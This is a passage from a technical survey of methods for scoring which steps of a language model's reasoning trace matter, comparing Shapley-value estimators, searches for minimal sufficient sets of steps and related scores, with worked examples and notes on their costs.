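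The paper also states that the average training update stays the same if each action is reinforced only by its own score. The proof covers only the sum of the scores, and the statement is false in a simple case. If a reward requires two correct actions and the agent gets each right half the time, the average update for the second action has the right sign but is only three quarters of the correct size.

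The experiments used small simulated environments. In one, the first of 100 actions chose between a branch where the last action determined the reward and a branch where a coin flip did. Several existing methods did as well as the new method or better without added noise, but the new method beat all of them with noise. In another environment, the agent had to make as many as 25 correct choices in a row while resisting a smaller immediate reward. Every run began with one successful example. Only the new method, combined with replay of high-credit episodes, worked on chains longer than 10 steps, but its performance fell on the longest chains. It needed fewer episodes there, but not less simulation in total.

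In the third environment, an agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Picking up the key received about as much credit as opening the door five steps later, which shows that credit can reach a setup step. However, the results depended heavily on the baseline policy. Nearly every step received similar credit when the baseline acted randomly, because all the steps were necessary, but the steps after the door received almost none when the baseline could already walk to the goal.

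This method would need changes to work on reasoning traces. The state of a trace is all the text so far, so even paraphrasing a sentence puts the model in a new state, and it then rewrites every later step, including those we meant to keep. Suppose the model that gets each multiplication right 90% of the time never words a sentence the same way twice. Replacing step 1 lowers its success rate by 0.19, whether or not we also replace step 2, and replacing step 2 alone lowers it by 0.10. The Shapley values are 0.14 for step 1 and 0.05 for step 2, although the steps are equally error-prone and equally necessary. Step 1 gets extra credit because replacing it also rewrites step 2. If we hold the other step fixed when we replace one, as in *Causal Agent Replay*, both Shapley values are 0.095.

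## The number of model calls and how to reduce it

Every exact score so far came from a small problem. Exact calculation stops being practical at around 20 to 25 steps, which give between one million and 34 million coalitions. A trace of 144 sentences has 2^144 coalitions, or about 2.2 × 10^43.

The numbers are more manageable if we test only the full trace and the versions that lack one, two or three steps:

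| Coalitions tested | Number | With 100 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| all | 2.2 × 10^43 | 2.2 × 10^45 |
| full trace and single deletions | 145 | 14,500 |
| the same plus all 10,296 pair deletions | 10,441 | about 1 million |
| the same plus all 487,344 triple deletions | 497,785 | about 50 million |

But these deletions measure each pair or triple only in the context where all the other steps are present.

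### What one value costs

If a coalition's value is the probability of the original answer, computing it takes only one forward pass, in which the model reads the text once without writing anything. For a coalition with half of the steps, the model reads about 2,100 tokens of reasoning. Causal Shapley values require the model to also write new sentences for the absent steps. With 100 rollouts, this adds about 210,000 tokens, and the model has to write the tokens in each rollout one after another.

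Prefix caching reduces how much text the model has to read. It stores the model's internal states for text already processed, so when a new text begins the same way, the model only processes what follows the first difference. This saves about half of the reading for single deletions, since the deleted sentence is on average in the middle, and about a third for pair deletions. It saves little for random coalitions that keep half of the steps, because even if we sort 10,000 of them by their beginnings, neighboring texts share less than a tenth of their length. For rollouts, the model can reuse the text before a given point for every continuation from there, but it still has to write each continuation.

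### Noise in single and pair scores

When v comes from rollouts, each of its values is an estimate. If the model answers correctly half the time, an estimate from 100 rollouts has a standard error of 0.05. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is 0.07. A pair's discrete derivative combines four estimates and has a standard error of 0.10, and a triple's combines eight and has a standard error of 0.14. To measure a pair as precisely as a single step, we need twice as many rollouts per coalition.

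Errors from approximating the model can grow faster as groups get larger. Heidari and colleagues replace the model with a tensor network, a compact function whose Shapley values they can calculate exactly. If the network's value for every coalition is within ε of the model's, scores for single steps are within 2ε of the correct ones and scores for pairs are within 4ε. The bound doubles with each further step in the group.

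Estimates of pair effects can be unreliable even when researchers test every combination. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent, such as tool use and planning. An equation with one coefficient per component predicted left-out combinations with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.872. Adding a term for each pair improved the fit to the measured data but lowered the R² for left-out combinations to 0.748. With 16 coefficients and 32 data points, the larger equation could fit noise. The estimate of a three-way effect was also imprecise, at 0.175 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352.

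Shared random draws reduce sampling noise. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.5 without a step and 0.6 with it. If we sample the two answers independently 100 times, the difference has a standard error of 0.07. Instead, we can draw one random number for both and count each answer as "yes" if the number is below its probability. The two answers then differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, and the standard error drops to 0.03. Shared draws also reduce the variance of a pair score, which is multiplied by 1 − ρ if every two of its four estimates have a correlation of ρ. The method works less well for long rollouts, because once two texts diverge, the same random number no longer leads to similar words.

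### Storing outputs or sampling them again

Naudot and colleagues compared two ways to handle random outputs in llmSHAP. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a list of 4 to 10 symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. The symptoms were the players, and a coalition's value was the similarity between the diagnosis from those symptoms alone and the diagnosis from the full list. Sampling a new output each time a coalition appears in the Shapley formula takes n × 2^n calls, or 10,240 for ten symptoms. Storing one output per coalition and reusing it takes 2^n calls, or 1,024 for ten symptoms.

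Scores from stored outputs stayed close to those from fresh sampling at every list length, while leave-one-out scores fluctuated more. The close match is expected because storing and resampling use the same formula and differ only in noise. Storing outputs also makes the scores add up to the correct total, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. For the same 10,240 calls, one could sample each coalition ten times and store the average, which would reduce the noise and keep the total correct.

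They also tested a shortcut that calculates Shapley values within a sliding window of three neighbouring features and keeps all features outside the window. A 144-step trace would need at most 1,136 calls. But the window would miss any repetition more than two sentences away, such as the conversion that the base-16 trace repeats about 20 sentences later.

### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value but averages each step's credit over a random sample of orders instead of all n! orders. Once we have stored v(∅) and v(N), each order of 144 steps takes 143 passes. Caching makes these passes faster because adding a step leaves the text before it unchanged. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the pencil problem, step 1 gets a credit of 1 in two thirds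 of the orders and 0 in the others, so its score has a standard error of about 0.047 after 100 orders.

Estimating small scores takes many more orders than estimating large ones. Suppose that the value of a 144-step trace jumps once from 0 to 1 in every order, and that each step is equally likely to cause the jump. Each step then has a score of 0.007. Reducing the standard error to half that score takes 572 orders, or about 82,000 passes. Finding a few dominant steps takes far fewer. After 100 orders, or 14,300 passes, a step with a score of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.022.

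If adding a step never lowers the value, we can also find the jump by binary search, which takes at most 8 passes per order instead of 143. But a real trace may contain misleading sentences that lower the value, and the search could then credit the wrong step.

Permutation sampling is much less efficient for pairs than for single steps. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) explains that an order contributes to a pair's Shapley interaction index only if the two steps are next to each other. Each order places only 143 of the 10,296 pairs side by side. Every neighbouring pair needs one extra coalition, so an order takes 286 passes. Testing each pair once on average takes 72 orders, or about 20,600 passes.

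### Using each pass for every score

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses each pass to improve the scores of all the steps. It samples coalitions, runs the model on them, and makes the same weighted fit as Faith-Shap, but with single-step scores only. Fitting to every coalition would give the exact Shapley values, so fitting to a sample estimates them.

The weights are highest for very small and very large coalitions. For 144 steps, 18% of the sampled coalitions keep only one step or lack only one, and 20% keep between a quarter and three quarters of the steps. About 40% keep more than three quarters, which suits reasoning traces in one respect, but another 40% keep less than a quarter.

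Scores fitted with Faith-Shap's weights can be poor at predicting the effects of other deletions. *SPEX* includes a test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and treats each sentence in the articles as a unit. For inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, Faith-Shap pair scores had an R² of −19 when predicting the effect of random deletions, while pair scores fitted with equal weight on every coalition reached 0.63. Inputs this short have few coalitions, so the gap probably comes mostly from the weights rather than sampling error. Faith-Shap is therefore a good choice for predicting the effects of deletions only if they resemble the ones its weights emphasise.

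SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, does for interaction indices what KernelSHAP does for single scores. It rewrites a pair's score as a weighted sum over all coalitions. The weight is positive if a coalition contains both steps or neither, and negative if it contains exactly one. In the pencil problem, every weight for the Shapley interaction index is 1/2 or −1/2, so steps 1 and 2 score

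½ v({1, 2}) + ½ v({1, 2, 3}) − ½ v({1, 3}) = ½.

The other coalitions have a value of 0. To estimate the sum, SHAP-IQ samples coalitions, divides each weighted value by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averages the results. Each pass updates the scores of all the pairs. If the budget allows, the method tests all of the smallest and largest coalitions and samples only the rest. After K samples, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of one sampled term.

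SHAP-IQ estimated the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index more accurately than permutation sampling on 14-word film-review sentences. Weighted regression estimated Faith-Shap more accurately than SHAP-IQ on those sentences, but less accurately on synthetic functions with 30 features. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

SHAP-IQ's weakness is its large σ². Permutation sampling compares coalitions that differ by one step, whereas SHAP-IQ adds and subtracts the values of unrelated coalitions, so its noise depends on how large those values are. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all coalition sizes are equally likely, the variance grows with log n for single steps but with n for pairs. As an extreme case, suppose any one of 144 steps is enough for the correct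 answer. All the true scores are then within 0.007 of zero. If no coalition size is tested exhaustively, a standard error of 0.05 would take about 4,500 coalitions for a single step and 125,000 for a pair.

### Coded masks

SPEX doesn't score every pair. It assumes that only a few groups of units have large effects, and it designs the masks, the patterns of present and absent units, so that it can identify those groups. It uses parity effects, which add to the output when an even number of the group's members are present and subtract from it when the number is odd. Like Möbius coefficients, parity effects can describe any value function, and we can convert one into the other. The procedure has four parts:

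1. Run the model on 256 masks with a regular structure and apply a Fourier transform to the outputs. This sorts all the group effects into 256 bins, each containing the sum of the effects that fall into it. If few groups matter, most bins contain at most one large effect.
2. Run the masks again with a chosen set of units switched, so that present units become absent and absent units become present. The effect in a bin changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the group's members.
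3. Repeat this with other sets. The pattern of signs in each bin then identifies the members of the group. The sets come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can usually identify the group even if noise reverses a few signs.
4. Do all of this with three different ways of sorting effects into bins. Whenever SPEX identifies an effect, it subtracts that effect from the other bins that contain it, which may isolate another one.

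For 93 to 215 units, SPEX uses the original masks and 40 switched sets, which requires 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 passes. Butler and Agarwal give about 20,000 for 100 units. Using 16 bins instead of 256 reduces the SPEX total to 1,968, but more effects then share a bin.

On HotpotQA inputs with 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX predicted the effects of masking random sets of sentences with an R² of 0.63, which leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The best methods without interactions reached 0.53. On inputs with 32 to 63 sentences, SPEX did slightly worse than a regression that included every pair (0.57 against 0.59). In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was among the exact three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Its code is set up for groups of up to about five units.

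### Reading interactions from fitted trees

Butler and Agarwal's ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many passes as SPEX for the same accuracy. It also assumes hierarchy, meaning that when a group has a large effect, most of the smaller groups inside it do too.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks that keep each unit with probability 1/2. It then trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from the mask. Each tree checks a series of units, such as whether step 12 is present and then whether step 40 is, and each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Units on the same path through a tree can interact, so ProxySPEX can calculate the group effects from the trees. With only about 200 of these effects, it predicts nearly as well as with all of them.

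Butler and Agarwal used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which would be about 2,100 to 8,300 for 144 steps. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the total time falls proportionally less than the number of passes. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on film reviews and five times as fast on image captions.

The evidence for hierarchy comes from the same two tasks. When a group had one of the largest effects, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member did too. This average includes single units, which score 100% whenever the empty group is also among the largest. Butler and Agarwal also measured the average only on functions that SPEX had fitted with an R² above 0.9, far better than its fit on HotpotQA.

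Thies and colleagues also fit boosted trees, but calculate the interactions from them much faster. They can then use sampling to estimate the interactions that the trees miss. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX and weighted regression. They recommend the sampling correction when there are fewer than 30 players or the budget is large, which meant more than 10,000 calls for medium-sized games. On a model that compares images with captions, with about 60 to 72 players, the correction took much longer to compute and didn't improve the scores. For most models, they could check accuracy against exact scores only with 25 players or fewer, so the results provide little evidence of how accurate the method would be on 144 sentences.

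### Sparsity and hierarchy in long traces

None of these studies tested reasoning traces. Redundancy is difficult for all the methods. Suppose a trace states a fact k times and any one copy is enough for the answer. Every group of copies then has a nonzero Möbius coefficient and a nonzero parity effect, and the parity effects all have the same size, 1/2^k.

| Copies of the fact | Groups with an effect | Size of each effect | Random masks that remove every copy |
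|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.125 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 31 | 0.031 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Repetition therefore fits the hierarchy assumption perfectly, since every smaller group has as large an effect as the whole group. In three-way parity, by contrast, only the triple has an effect, so SPEX should find it easily, while boosted trees have no smaller effects to build on.

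A trace that repeats a fact doesn't fit the sparsity assumption, because the number of effects roughly doubles with each copy. The effects also become too small to detect. With ten copies, only about 8 of 8,300 random masks would remove every copy. A method could predict the outputs for the other masks almost perfectly without detecting that the model needs the fact, so a high R² is weak evidence that the method has found the redundancy.

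Long calculations cause a similar problem. If an answer needs 20 steps, a mask that keeps each sentence with probability one half keeps all 20 about once in a million times, so almost every output is wrong. If the mask keeps each sentence with probability 95%, all 20 steps survive 36% of the time, but both copies of a repeated fact are removed only 0.25% of the time, so no single deletion rate suits both problems. Sampling all coalition sizes equally often, as Thies and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise. Scoring the log-probability of the answer can also help, because it may show which steps bring the model closer to the correct answer even when no mask produces it.

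### A budget for one trace

For a trace of 144 sentences, a practical plan could combine grouping, screening and pair tests, using the probability of the original answer as the value:

1. Merge the sentences into 24 blocks of about six, at paragraph breaks where possible.
2. Delete each block and each pair of blocks.
3. Estimate the blocks' Shapley values from 100 random orders.
4. Keep the blocks that matter in either test. Suppose there are six. Delete the other 18 together and check that the answer survives. If it doesn't, restore some of them.
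5. Split the six blocks into their 36 sentences, and delete each sentence and each pair from the shortened trace.
6. Sample 1,500 coalitions of the 36 sentences, covering all sizes equally, and calculate pair scores from fitted trees.

| Stage | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Full trace and question alone | 2 |
| Single and pair deletions of blocks | 24 + 276 = 300 |
| Random orders of blocks | 100 × 23 = 2,300 |
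| Check of the shortened trace | 1 |
| Single and pair deletions of sentences | 36 + 630 = 666 |
| Sampled coalitions for the trees | 1,500 |
| **Total** | **4,769** |

The plan takes about 4,770 passes, less than half of the 10,441 needed to delete every pair of sentences, and it tests more contexts. At about 4,200 tokens per trace, the model would process at most 20 million tokens. Sampling 100 rollouts per coalition would take about 477,000 continuations, so it makes sense to save rollouts for the few pairs that stand out at the end.

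Some useful blocks will still look unimportant in the screening by chance. If the value jumps once in every order, a block with an average score of 0.042 has a standard error of 0.02 after 100 orders. The final pair scores describe only the shortened trace, so they won't show whether a dropped block repeated one of the 36 sentences.

One way to make fewer model calls is to delete each of the 144 sentences once and test pairs only among those whose removal changes the answer. This would miss steps that can replace each other, as in the pencil problem. At the 0.9% rate that Zhai and colleagues found on MATH-500, only about one sentence would qualify, leaving no pairs to test.

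Deleting pairs of blocks detects a fact that appears in two blocks. If the fact appears in three, deleting any pair leaves at least one copy, so the answer stays the same. Adding blocks in random orders can still detect it, because each of the three blocks gets credit whenever it is added before the other two.

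## Searching for sets of steps that suffice

Someone who wants to shorten a trace or check the argument behind an answer may need only a small set of steps that still gives the answer, rather than a score for every step. Finding such a set takes far fewer model calls than measuring how all the steps interact.

A set of steps is sufficient if the model gives its original answer when it has only the question and those steps. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any one of its steps changes the answer, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer steps. Chowdhury and Manocha call a smallest sufficient set a minimal core. Every smallest set is irreducible, but an irreducible set may not be smallest. For example, if the model gives its original answer whenever it has either step A or both B and C, but not with B or C alone, then {B, C} is irreducible even though {A} is smaller.

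In the pencil problem, the sufficient sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. {1, 2} and {1, 3} tie for smallest, so the trace has no single core. Chowdhury and Manocha accept this and say they aim to study how large such sets are, not to recover one canonical explanation.

### Deleting steps one after another

Testing every set would take 2^n checks. Chowdhury and Manocha use greedy backward elimination instead:

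1. Start with the full trace.
2. Delete each remaining step in turn, and check whether the answer survives without it.
3. Among the deletions that preserve the answer, make the least harmful one permanent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every further deletion would change the answer.

This takes at most n(n + 1)/2 checks, or 10,440 for a trace of 144 steps. The result is always irreducible, because the procedure stops only when it can't delete any single step. In the pencil problem it can't delete step 1, and steps 2 and 3 tie. Chowdhury and Manocha break ties by position. If the rule is to delete the earlier step, the procedure deletes step 2 (the multiplication) and keeps step 3 (the copy).

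One pass through the trace, with 144 checks, would be enough if adding steps to a sufficient set never made it insufficient. A step that we can't delete from a large set would then also be needed in any smaller one. Real traces can break this rule, for example when one sentence makes a sign error and a later sentence corrects it. If we delete only the correction, the model uses the wrong sign, and if we delete only the error, it may "correct" a sign that was right. Deleting both would be harmless, but greedy elimination deletes one step at a time, so an irreducible set can still contain a useless pair.

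### How much the minimal-core study removed

Chowdhury and Manocha found that an average of 46% of steps were removable across four models and six benchmarks, with about ten steps per trace. The removable share was 51% to 61% on school arithmetic but 34% to 47% on harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

The procedure accepts a deletion only if the model still gives its original answer, so it should preserve every answer, but it did so in only 86% of cases. The paper doesn't explain the gap. If the checks involved any randomness, some deletions may have passed by chance, and running dozens of checks per trace makes this more likely. Retesting each finished core with fresh samples would show how often this happens.

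They also compared three ways to choose which steps to delete. The table shows how often the original answer survived, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Method | 40% of steps removed | 50% of steps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 57% | 47% |
| Lowest leave-one-out score first | 77% | 70% |
| Greedy elimination | 84% | 79% |

The second method calculates the leave-one-out scores once, while greedy elimination remeasures the harm after every deletion. If steps didn't interact, remeasuring would make no difference, so the gain of 7 to 9 points is a sign of interaction. The gain probably overstates the effect, because when greedy elimination could not reach the target, Chowdhury and Manocha reported the smaller deletion it achieved.

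They warn that leave-one-out scores can miss steps that replace each other. This may partly explain their finding that the three highest-scoring steps hold 65% of the total positive score. In the pencil problem, for example, step 1 holds 100% of the positive score only because steps 2 and 3 hide each other's effect.

Models given a core from a different model reproduced that model's answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% when given the full trace and 64% when given the same number of randomly chosen steps. The cores therefore keep information that other models can use, but a core that contains a sentence stating the answer would pass this test easily.

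### Sets that are prefixes

The search is simpler if we only consider prefixes, the first k steps of the trace. A trace of n steps has only n prefixes, and none of them skips a step. Zhai and colleagues found that they could cut between 61% and 93% of the steps from the end of a correct trace, across eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the model still answered correctly. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, they could cut between 46% and 85%.

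In the pencil problem, the shortest sufficient prefix is {1, 2}, so this search keeps the calculation and drops the copy. But it also keeps any filler before the prefix's last step.

### Cores without the stated answer

Nikankin and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, search within such a prefix. They first remove the sentences that give away the answer. Depending on the model and benchmark, only 33% to 71% of the correct traces that had passed their earlier filters were still sufficient without those sentences, and their results describe only those traces.

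They require two things of a core. Sufficiency is the share of five forced answers that are correct, and it must be at least 0.8. Attainability measures how naturally the model could have written the shortened text. It uses perplexity, which is higher the more unlikely a model finds a text:

attainability = 1 − (perplexity of the subset − perplexity of the full trace) / (perplexity of the bare answer − perplexity of the full trace).

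A subset of steps scores 1 if the model gives the answer the same probability as it does with the full trace, and 0 if the probability is the same as with no reasoning. The threshold is again 0.8, though any value between 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar cores.

Nikankin and colleagues then deleted steps in three orders. The first starts with the steps that least influence later steps. They measured this influence with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in a step's internal representation would change the probability of later text. The second order follows a ranking by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third is random. The table shows the share of the prefix that remained, averaged over five models.

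| Order of deletion | HARP (competition problems) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Least influence first | 26% | 24% |
| Random | 28% | 27% |
| Ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 37% |

Random deletion came within a few points of the best method, and for one model on HARP it left a smaller core (24.1% against 26.3%). Most of the reduction therefore comes from checking the answer after each deletion rather than from knowing which steps matter. The influence scores may mainly make the search faster, by letting it discard many steps at once. Gemini's ranking did worse than chance, consistent with the earlier evidence that readers of a trace are poor judges of what the model depends on.

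The prefixes were 34% to 64% of the original traces, so these cores contain very roughly 7% to 19% of all the steps. Chowdhury and Manocha kept more than half of the steps, but their traces were much shorter and probably contained less repetition.

Nikankin and colleagues also intervened on single steps in otherwise complete traces. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its internal activations with averages from other contexts. These interventions had no meaningful effect on sufficiency in the vast majority of cases, which the researchers attribute to redundancy in the trace. In an irreducible core, however, removing any single step makes the core insufficient. A step that is dispensable in the full trace can therefore become essential once the steps that could replace it are gone, as step 2 of the pencil problem does in {1, 2}.

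### Predicting which steps survive

Membership in a core seems to depend on more than the order of deletion, because classifiers can often predict it from a step itself. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish steps that stayed in the core from an equal number that the search discarded at the start. The probes were right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at most 60% of the time, even when it could read the whole prefix.

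A step's activations can reflect only the text up to that point, so the model has some information about the step's importance before it writes the later steps that use it. The earlier text also matters, since accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the model processed a step without it.

The original labels came from gradients, so the probes might have learned only to imitate the gradient ranking. To check this, the researchers trained new probes on cores from random deletion, and these were still 75% to 83% accurate. This is good evidence that some steps are reliably harder to remove than others. But the original probes' accuracy is somewhat inflated, because the researchers left out steps of intermediate importance and reported the best accuracy reached on the evaluation data at any point in training. The probes also don't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

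### The True-Thinking Score

The True-Thinking Score of Zhao and colleagues applies necessity and sufficiency to single steps. It averages the size of a step's effect across two conditions, one with the earlier steps intact and one with their numbers altered, and ignores all later steps.

If we treat an altered step as absent, we can compare the score with Shapley values:

| | Answer needs both of two steps | Either of two steps suffices | Each of two steps adds half | Pencil problem |
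|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-Thinking Score | 0 and 1/2 | 1 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0, 1/2 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |

For the second of two steps, the two scores agree if neither of the step's effects is negative, because both scores average the same two effects. The first step has no earlier steps to alter, so its score is just its effect alone, which is why step 1 of the pencil problem scores 0. Step 3 also scores 0, because it helps only when step 1 is intact and step 2 is altered, and the method alters either all the earlier steps or none. Keeping only the steps with positive scores would leave {2}, which isn't sufficient.

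Some of the low-scoring steps, even those called "decorative" (scores of 0.005 or less), may therefore be groundwork like step 1, which has no effect until a later step uses it. Low scores were common. Nearly 30% of steps were "decorative" even in Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score of the recent models tested. In a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

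The score is still useful for pruning. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH, accuracy stayed close to its original level, but it fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. The test would be more convincing if they had first removed steps that state the answer. Such steps should score high, because the model can copy the answer from them even when the earlier numbers are wrong. They would therefore remain after pruning and could be enough to preserve accuracy by themselves.

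They also fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 pruned traces. On MATH, its accuracy stayed at 88% while the average trace fell by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens. They incorrectly describe this as a 66% reduction.

### Steering a model towards a step

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a link between their score and the model's internals. They subtracted the average internal state at steps with a score of zero from the average at steps with scores of at least 0.9. The difference is a direction that they could add to or subtract from the model's state while it processed a step. This is called steering, and they tested it on steps with altered numbers:

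- In the engagement test, the model originally answers correctly despite the altered step. The researchers add the direction and count how often the answer becomes wrong, as it should if the model starts to use the step.
- In the disengagement test, the altered step originally leads to a wrong answer. They subtract the direction and count how often the answer becomes correct.

These results on MATH use a direction from a different set of problems. Each figure is for the layer where steering worked best.

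| Model | Engagement: direction / random vector | Disengagement: direction / random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 49.8% / 2.0% | 69.2% / 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 14.0% / 5.0% | 54.2% / 47.9% |
| Nemotron | 59.5% / 21.5% | 56.3% / 44.6% |

The engagement results are stronger than the disengagement results. In the disengagement test, a random vector often works almost as well, probably because any disturbance can make the model lose track of a wrong number. Even in the engagement test, an answer counts if it becomes wrong in any way. The evidence would be better if the new answer were the one that follows from the altered number.

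Another comparison supports using both contexts. When the researchers chose steps only by their effect in the intact context, the direction changed 10.0% and 41.6% of answers in the two tests. Choosing them by the full score raised these figures to 38.0% and 62.5%. Measuring a step's effect in an altered context therefore seems to reveal something about how the model uses the step that the intact context alone does not.

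Basu and Chakraborty instead penalize sufficiency, which they take as a sign of duplicated information. They multiply the share of necessary steps by a factor that falls when steps suffice on their own. Two interchangeable steps therefore get a combined score of zero, whereas their True-Thinking Scores are 1 and 1/2.

The tokens with high necessity can also differ from those with high sufficiency. In one arithmetic solution from *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), the tokens with high necessity were mostly the numbers in the calculation and the final answer. Those with high sufficiency included words about buying and spending, whose internal states helped a model that had no reasoning to read.

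### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take their definition from the work of Judea Pearl on causation. The probability of necessity and sufficiency of a step is the probability that the model answers correctly with the original trace and would answer incorrectly if the step were replaced and the rest rewritten. If the original trace always leads to the correct answer, this is simply

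1 − P(correct answer after replacing the step).

Their pruning method starts with a trace that gives the correct answer and goes through it from left to right. For each step, a model writes a replacement and several continuations, which should differ in meaning from the original step and everything after it. A second model judges the resulting traces. The method keeps the step if enough of them fail and drops it otherwise.

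If the new text didn't have to differ, the model would redo the multiplications in the pencil problem, and every step would look unnecessary. If the model can't repeat them, replacing step 1 or step 2 leaves the weak model with too much to calculate without writing it out, so both steps score 1 unless the model finds another method. Step 3 scores 0, because the model can subtract as soon as it has steps 1 and 2. The method then keeps {1, 2}. In practice, the method may not always enforce the requirement that the text differ, since only one of the prompts that Yu and colleagues print tells the model not to repeat the meaning of the step it is replacing.

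On MATH-500, one version of the method shortened traces from 9.2 steps to 5.5, while accuracy rose from 82.6% to 86.6%. On AIME, the same version removed almost nothing (12.5 steps to 12.3). The method uses the correct answer and generates many alternative traces, which may give it extra chances to find a correct one, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the dropped steps were harmful. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on 1,229 pruned traces. One model's traces shrank from 77.4 steps to 36.3 on MATH-500, and its accuracy rose from 84.6% to 91.7%. The pruned traces are therefore good training material, but this result doesn't show which steps the original model relied on.

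### What sets and scores tell a reader

A sufficient set supports a testable claim that the model still gives this answer when given these steps. Single-step scores don't support such a claim, because steps with high scores may not be enough together. But one sufficient set gives little information about the steps outside it. Someone who sees only {1, 3} might conclude that the multiplication in step 2 was irrelevant.

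The full list of irreducible sets is much more informative. As long as extra steps never lose the answer, a coalition preserves it exactly when it contains one of these sets. Each step then belongs to one of three groups:

| Irreducible sets that contain the step | Meaning | Pencil problem |
|---|---|---|
| all | the answer always needs it | step 1 |
| some | other steps can replace it | steps 2 and 3 |
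| none | it never makes a difference | none |

The list also distinguishes cases that pair scores do not. It consists of the three pairs of steps for the majority rule, and of the single set of all three steps when the answer needs every step.

Listing every smallest sufficient set of steps is rarely practical. If an answer needs ten facts and the trace states each of them twice, there are 1,024 such sets, and a greedy search returns one of them. Shapley values are more compact here, since each of the 20 steps gets 1/20, but they don't show which steps are copies of each other.

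An option that needs fewer checks is to find one core and then repeat the search once for each step in it, leaving that step out. If the rest of the trace isn't sufficient, the answer needs that step. Otherwise, the search finds a new core, which shows what can replace the step. In the pencil problem, starting from {1, 2}, excluding step 1 loses the answer and excluding step 2 leads to {1, 3}. If each search makes one pass through the trace, a core of 20 steps in a 144-step trace would take about 3,000 checks.

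Unlike scores, sets also require each step to be either in or out. A step that raises the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.95 may not appear in any core if the model would give the same answer without it. A stricter test of sufficiency would keep more of these steps, but the cutoff would still be arbitrary.

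## Failures known from feature attribution, applied to steps

Most objections to Shapley values come from research on tables and images, where the players are input features such as a person's income or a pixel. We can keep or remove steps, as we can features, but some of the objections depend on conditions that a reasoning trace doesn't meet.

### Repeating a fact lowers its credit

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, describes how adding a copy of one feature can change another feature's score, even though the model's predictions on real data stay the same. A model uses features A and B, and we add C, an exact copy of B. When A and B are the only players, A's Shapley value gives a weight of 1/2 to what A adds alone and 1/2 to what it adds once B is known. With C as a third player, the weights become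 1/3 and 2/3.

Suppose the answer in a trace needs step 1 and a fact that the model states k times, and any one copy of the fact is enough. The pencil problem is the case k = 2. Step 1 gets the credit unless it comes before every copy, which happens in one of every k + 1 orders. Step 1 therefore scores k/(k + 1), and the copies together score 1/(k + 1).

| Copies of the fact | Step 1 | All copies together | Each copy |
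|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With nine copies, step 1 seems nine times as important as the fact, although the answer needs both.

Repetition can also raise a fact's credit. If either step 1 or any copy of the fact is enough for the answer, the k copies together score k/(k + 1) and step 1 scores 1/(k + 1). With more copies, the fact tends to appear earlier in a random order, which lowers its credit when the answer needs both step 1 and the fact, and raises it when either is enough.

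The scores are arguably correct about sentences, since each copy is easy to replace and step 1 is not, and this is useful to an editor. But they mislead an auditor who wants to know which facts, rather than which sentences, the answer depends on.

Knowing which step copied which doesn't stop the copy from changing the other steps' scores. When asymmetric Shapley values used only the orders that put the original before its copy, and counted those orders equally, step 1 of the pencil problem still scored 2/3 instead of the 1/2 it would get without the copy. Kumar and colleagues state that if C is known to be an effect of B, asymmetric Shapley values give A and B the same scores with or without C, but this is false when all the orders that put B before C count equally.

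### Scoring the copies as a group

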